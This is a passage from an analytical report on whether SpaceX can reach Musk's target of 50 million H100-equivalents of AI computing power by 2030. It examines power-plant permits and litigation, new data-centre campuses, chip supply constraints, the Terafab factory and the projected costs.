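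State and local regulators have mostly sided with the company. The Shelby County Health Department said that the turbines at Colossus 1, which eventually numbered 35, were exempt, but did not say under which rule. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 of them. Mississippi's regulator also appears to have accepted the "mobile" argument. On 15 June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the NAACP case and have it dismissed, saying that the suit threatened AI innovation and that Grok supports military operations.

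Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, disagreed in the 28 July 2026 letter to Musk that lists the turbine counts. He called the company's reading of the law "clearly wrong" and cited a January 2026 rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency said it regulates even portable turbines as stationary sources. According to the committee's Democrats, the Colossus 2 turbines could emit about 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than any other source in Mississippi, Tennessee or Arkansas. Pallone also warned that a future administration could still bring a case, since the time limit is five years.

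The court has so far agreed with the NAACP on the main legal question. In October Judge Debra Brown allowed the Justice Department to take part in the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case and wrote that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026).

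An order to switch off the turbines would cut off most of Colossus 2's power until the permanent plant or the grid could replace it. Even as the company interprets the rules, turbines could run without permits for only a year, which ended around September 2026 for the first ones unless it moved or replaced them. If other courts follow Judge Brown, SpaceX could no longer count on starting new sites with unpermitted turbines, which saved it so much time in Memphis.

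### Texas and Arizona

On 12 November 2026 SpaceX announced two more campuses, at a planned cost of more than $74 billion. The smaller one is at Starbase, the Texas city around its launch site. SpaceX plans to generate all the power there with gas, and this time it obtained a permit first. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the state approved 35 turbines with a total capacity of 750 megawatts on 16 November. The permit caps nitrogen oxide emissions at 248 tons a year. The trailer-mounted turbines at Colossus 2 have about twice the capacity but could emit 20 times as much. After cooling and losses, 750 megawatts could run Rubin chips equivalent to roughly 1.5 million H100s.

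Local politics are less favourable. On 17 November Cameron County's commissioners voted 3–2 against pursuing talks on a ten-year property-tax exemption. Starbase's city commission, two of whose three members work for SpaceX, is due to vote on a similar exemption on 9 December (Giella, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*). Texas's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to freeze data-centre approvals until lawmakers pass new protections. The Starbase campus already has its air permit, so a freeze may delay SpaceX's later projects in Texas more than this one.

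The larger campus, in Cochise County, Arizona, would draw 6 gigawatts when complete, enough to run about 12 million H100e of Rubin chips, or about a quarter of the target. Unlike Starbase, it would take its power from the grid, through two local cooperatives. It depends on expanding the neighbouring Apache power station, which SpaceX says would grow from about 1 gigawatt to more than 6. The application also lists $3.6 billion in grid works.

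Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the county on 19 November to postpone its decision until state and federal agencies had reviewed the project. She noted that 6 gigawatts is nearly 20 percent of the state's generating capacity. SpaceX asked the county to keep to its schedule. On 1 December the county supervisors voted 3–0 to tell Mayes that her request deserved no more weight than a letter from any non-resident (De Leon, 2026, *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*).

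The county's planning commission is also due to vote on 9 December. Its staff recommend approval with 13 conditions (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). SpaceX would build in four stages and could not connect any stage until the cooperatives confirmed that they had enough power for it. Approval would therefore allow SpaceX to use the land for a data center but would not guarantee the electricity supply. Staff also counted more than 1,000 public comments, which they described as "overwhelmingly opposed".

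If finished, both campuses would add only about 4.8 gigawatts of IT power to the 2.9 planned for the end of 2026. With Rubin chips, that would make about 17 million H100e, a third of the goal. To reach it, SpaceX needs several more sites of this size, and public opinion is turning against them. In November's elections, voters opposed data-centre development in 37 of 38 local ballot contests with complete counts, according to Occhino.

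### Data centres in orbit

Musk proposes to get round these limits by putting the computers in space. In the right orbit, solar panels work without interruption from night or clouds, and the sunlight is about 40 percent stronger than on the ground, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. Musk predicted on that podcast in February 2026 that in five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that the technology is unproven. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, don't expect orbital data centres to match the cost of those on Earth until the late 2030s, although they think some could be viable sooner. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 16 gigawatts by 2030 includes very little in space. Even Musk's prediction is for early 2031, after the deadline for the 50 million, so the goal will almost certainly depend on power plants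 on the ground.

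## Could the company get and pay for the chips, and what do independent projections imply?

SpaceX needs another 48 million H100e by July 2030, beyond the 1.75 million it had in Memphis in early December 2026. It would have to multiply its computing power by about 2.5 every year, which is close to the growth rate of the whole industry. If the industry keeps growing that fast, the company could reach the goal by keeping its present share of the world's AI chips. Paying for them looks harder, because the remaining capacity would cost about $1.55 trillion at Colossus 2 prices, and analysts' forecasts imply that SpaceX will spend only a third to a half of that.

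### The growth required

| Starting point | H100e | Multiple still needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 181 | 2.8 times |
| 15 June 2026 | 1.39 million | 36 | 2.4 times |
| Early December 2026 | 1.75 million | 29 | 2.5 times |
| End of 2026, if SpaceX meets its plan | 3.3 million | 15 | 2.1 times |

The first three rows use Epoch AI's site estimates, and the growth rates are simple calculations. SpaceX is ahead of schedule, since steady growth toward the goal from July 2025 would have put it at about 1.15 million H100e by now. But it has lost some of its lead since June, because its computing power rose only 26 percent in nearly six months, which is equivalent to multiplying by 1.6 each year.

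The largest data centres have been growing faster than the goal requires. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows 3.3-fold a year. The trend is based on only ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them at random to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record, so no single company had to sustain that pace.

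Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Musk's goal of 50 million would take more than 13 sites of that size.

OpenAI is a better precedent for a whole company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. But OpenAI rents nearly all of those chips, and it started with a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI warns that once the leading AI companies use a large share of that supply, their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production.

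### The company's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates the world stock from chip sales, using the same 8-bit rate as for Memphis. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that makers have delivered, including some not yet running, and does not subtract retired chips. An earlier count was roughly 15 million H100e in late 2025. A newer count is 20.2 million for all chips sold through the end of that year, which Epoch AI assumes were running by 31 March 2026. A week later, the two Colossus sites held 832,000 H100e, or 4.1 percent of the newer count.

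Epoch AI's estimates of growth in computing capacity have come down. It earlier found that the world's total had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In November 2026, its *Data Insights* put growth over a year at 2.6 times. It now estimates that new capacity, meaning the chips sold each quarter, has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

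The table starts from 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026 and applies different growth rates up to 22 July 2030.

| World growth per year | World stock in July 2030 | Share that 50 million would be | What a constant 4 percent would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 400 million | 12.5% | 16 million |
| 2.5 times | 1.05 billion | 4.8% | 42 million |
| 2.6 times | 1.24 billion | 4.0% | 50 million |
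| 3.3 times | 3.5 billion | 1.4% | 139 million |

If the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, a company with 4 percent of it would reach Musk's goal of 50 million H100-equivalents, but at a factor of 2.5 it would fall 8 million short. SpaceX's share has probably risen to a little under 5 percent since the spring, which would be just enough to reach the goal even at the slower rate.

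The lower three rows require an enormous amount of money. At the price SpaceX paid for Colossus 2, a billion H100e would cost more than $30 trillion. Epoch AI puts the world's current capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Either chips must become much cheaper or growth in computing power must slow well before 2030. If growth slows to a doubling each year, SpaceX would need an eighth of the world's AI computing power to reach Musk's goal, about three times its share in April.

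Musk's other claim, that xAI would have more AI computing power than everyone else combined, is much more demanding than the 50 million goal because it requires more than half the world's stock. Even if that stock only doubles each year, xAI would need over 200 million H100e in July 2030, and more by the claim's own deadline that December. Fifty million would be a majority only if the world's total stayed below 100 million. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, judging by the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million by July 2030.

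In December 2025, SpaceXAI also probably used the least computing power of the five leading AI developers that Epoch AI compared. Epoch AI estimates that it used 615,000 H100e, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI lab each used between 1 and 1.74 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

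### How earlier forecasts have held up

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown by a factor of 2.5 each year since 2019, while their cost and power needs had doubled annually. If those trends continued, the largest machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the summary quoted by Human Progress.

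The largest site has so far grown faster than the trend. Starting from the 200,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in February 2025, the trend gives about 1 million for the largest site in early December 2026, but Colossus 2 had nearly 1.5 million. Extended to July 2030, the trend gives about 29 million H100e for a single machine. To reach 50 million, SpaceX would need nearly two machines of that size, or a larger number of ordinary sites.

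AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 with a scenario of how AI might develop, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That growth combines a yearly gain of 1.35 times from better chips with one of 1.65 times from making more of them. The projection implied roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost exactly what Epoch AI later counted. If the same growth continued after 2027, the world would have about 800 million in July 2030. Musk's 50 million would be 6 percent of that, so SpaceX would have to raise its share somewhat.

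Epoch AI's own forecasting record on Memphis is also good. In November 2025 it projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the site had 1.475 million by the end of November. Its timing was less accurate, as it expected the site to pass one gigawatt, including cooling and losses, in February 2026, two to four months before the site did.

### Packaging, memory and Nvidia's other customers

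AI chips require three things that have been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*: silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The wafers carry the computing circuits and come mostly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the circuits. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the circuits and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them.

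The wafer shortage is the easiest to relieve. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, but over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM. TSMC can shift wafer production from phones and other products to AI chips, and appears to be doing so. The research firm TrendForce, as quoted by Live in the Future, puts AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity at 36 percent in 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Packaging and memory suppliers have no comparable capacity to shift, so they have to build new plants.

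According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent. Part of the rise may come from newer chips carrying more memory, but the extra memory still makes each chip more expensive to produce.

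SpaceX also has to compete for Nvidia's output. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 65 percent of the total for the five chipmakers Voronoi lists. If its shipments have grown 2.5-fold a year since, it shipped about 17 million H100e between October 2025 and September 2026. Starting with its first cluster in October 2025, Colossus 2 gained 1.2 million H100e by early December 2026, so SpaceX probably received around 7 percent of Nvidia's output.

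Nvidia's supply might be enough. If its output keeps growing at the same rate, the 48 million H100e SpaceX still needs would be about 5 percent of what Nvidia ships by July 2030. If output only doubles each year, SpaceX would need 12 percent, and other customers would have to accept less. The estimate also depends on Rubin, the only generation Musk says SpaceX will now install. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by July 2026.

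Some competitors depend less on Nvidia because they design their own chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more computing power than SpaceX has running in Memphis. TPUs still use the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips, so Google's growth can limit how many chips Nvidia can sell to SpaceX.

### Terafab

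Musk wants to escape these shortages by making chips himself. In May 2026 TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) described a $55 billion chip factory that SpaceX was planning with Intel. In August SpaceX and Tesla chose Grimes County, Texas, as the site for the project, called Terafab. The first investment is $16.8 billion, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026), and the plant would have over 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and at least 3,000 employees. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment* reports that the total could reach $119 billion.

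Terafab is unlikely to contribute much by July 2030. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips, with a timeline that extends to 2028. Even if the partners meet those dates, they would have about two years to start large-scale production and get the chips into data centres. The $16.8 billion is also less than SpaceX's total capital spending in one recent quarter, and a seventh of what the full project might cost.

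Much of Terafab's output would go elsewhere. Stimson (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant*, reports that the factory will make chips for Tesla's Optimus robots and Cybercabs and for data centres in space. Chips in robots and cars wouldn't count towards the goal, and SpaceX is unlikely to have many data centres in orbit by 2030. Terafab could help indirectly if Tesla then bought fewer chips from TSMC. Evertiq calls the plant "vertically integrated", which suggests that it would handle several stages of production. TechInsights questions whether Musk's wider plans are feasible given the limits of physics, capital markets and the supply chain.

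### The bill

Epoch AI estimates that by June 2026 Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion and had a capacity of 1,112,000 H100e. The cost includes the chips, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and labour, and works out at about $32,000 per H100e. At that price, 50 million H100e would cost $1.6 trillion.

Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion for 276,000 H100e, or about $47,000 per H100e. Its first H100 cluster cost $53,000 per H100e, and Blackwell chips cut that by about 40 percent, to $32,700 for the first cluster at Colossus 2. The price has barely moved within the Blackwell generation, with Epoch AI projecting about $31,200 for the next expansion. SpaceX needs newer chips to lower the price further.

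Rubin will lower the cost per H100e by an uncertain amount. Epoch AI gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and Colossus 2 comes to about $43 billion per gigawatt. If the cost per gigawatt stays the same, Rubin's better efficiency would reduce the cost per H100e to between $10,900 and $13,700, depending on how much power each chip draws.

| Price per H100e | Cost of the remaining 48 million | Average per year until July 2030 |
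|---|---|---|
| $46,700 (Colossus 1) | $2.26 trillion | $620 billion |
| $32,200 (Colossus 2) | $1.55 trillion | $430 billion |
| $13,700 (Rubin, higher power estimate) | $660 billion | $180 billion |
| $10,900 (Rubin, Nvidia's power figure) | $530 billion | $145 billion |

The Rubin rows may be too optimistic. They imply that one Rubin GPU, with its share of the building and equipment, would cost $96,000 to $121,000, compared with $81,000 for a Blackwell. SpaceX would get 3.5 times the computing power for 20 to 50 percent more money. Nvidia has little reason to offer such a bargain while demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and rising memory costs also push the price up.

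SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). More than $16.4 billion of that went to AI, an annual pace of about $66 billion. To meet Musk's goal at Colossus 2's price, AI spending would have to rise more than sixfold and stay at that level until the deadline. Even at the lowest Rubin price, it would have to more than double.

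Analysts expect SpaceX's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, according to the consensus figures Gerut cites. If spending grows steadily between those years and then stays at the 2028 level, with the same 84 percent going to AI, SpaceX would spend about $520 billion on AI by July 2030. That would cover the remaining chips only if they cost an average of at most $10,800 per H100e, a third of the price at Colossus 2. If spending instead kept growing at the same rate after 2028, the AI total would be about $800 billion, and SpaceX could pay about $16,500 per H100e. The expected budget could therefore cover the goal if Rubin is as cheap as the table assumes, but with little to spare unless spending keeps rising after 2028.

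SpaceX may build more cheaply than Epoch AI's average suggests. A draft of its prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure SpaceX removed from the later version, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That figure can hardly include the chips, because it would leave only about $5,000 for each Blackwell GPU and everything around it. It seems to cover the building, power and cooling, for which Epoch AI's typical figure is $14 million per megawatt of server power. If SpaceX could build every site that cheaply, it would save about a quarter of the total cost.

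Morningstar used the draft figure to calculate that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month. If the two clusters cost $18.6 billion including chips, as Epoch AI estimates, repayment would take about 15 months. That would still be quick, but it depends on Anthropic staying, and Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice.

Rent of about $26 billion a year from Anthropic and Google covers about 40 percent of SpaceX's current AI spending. The company's operating profit in the third quarter was $2.79 billion, a seventh of its capital spending, so it will have to borrow or sell shares to expand much faster. Analysts expect its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of SpaceX's largest competitors, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on course to exceed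 their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so SpaceX may have to compete with them for lenders as well as chips.
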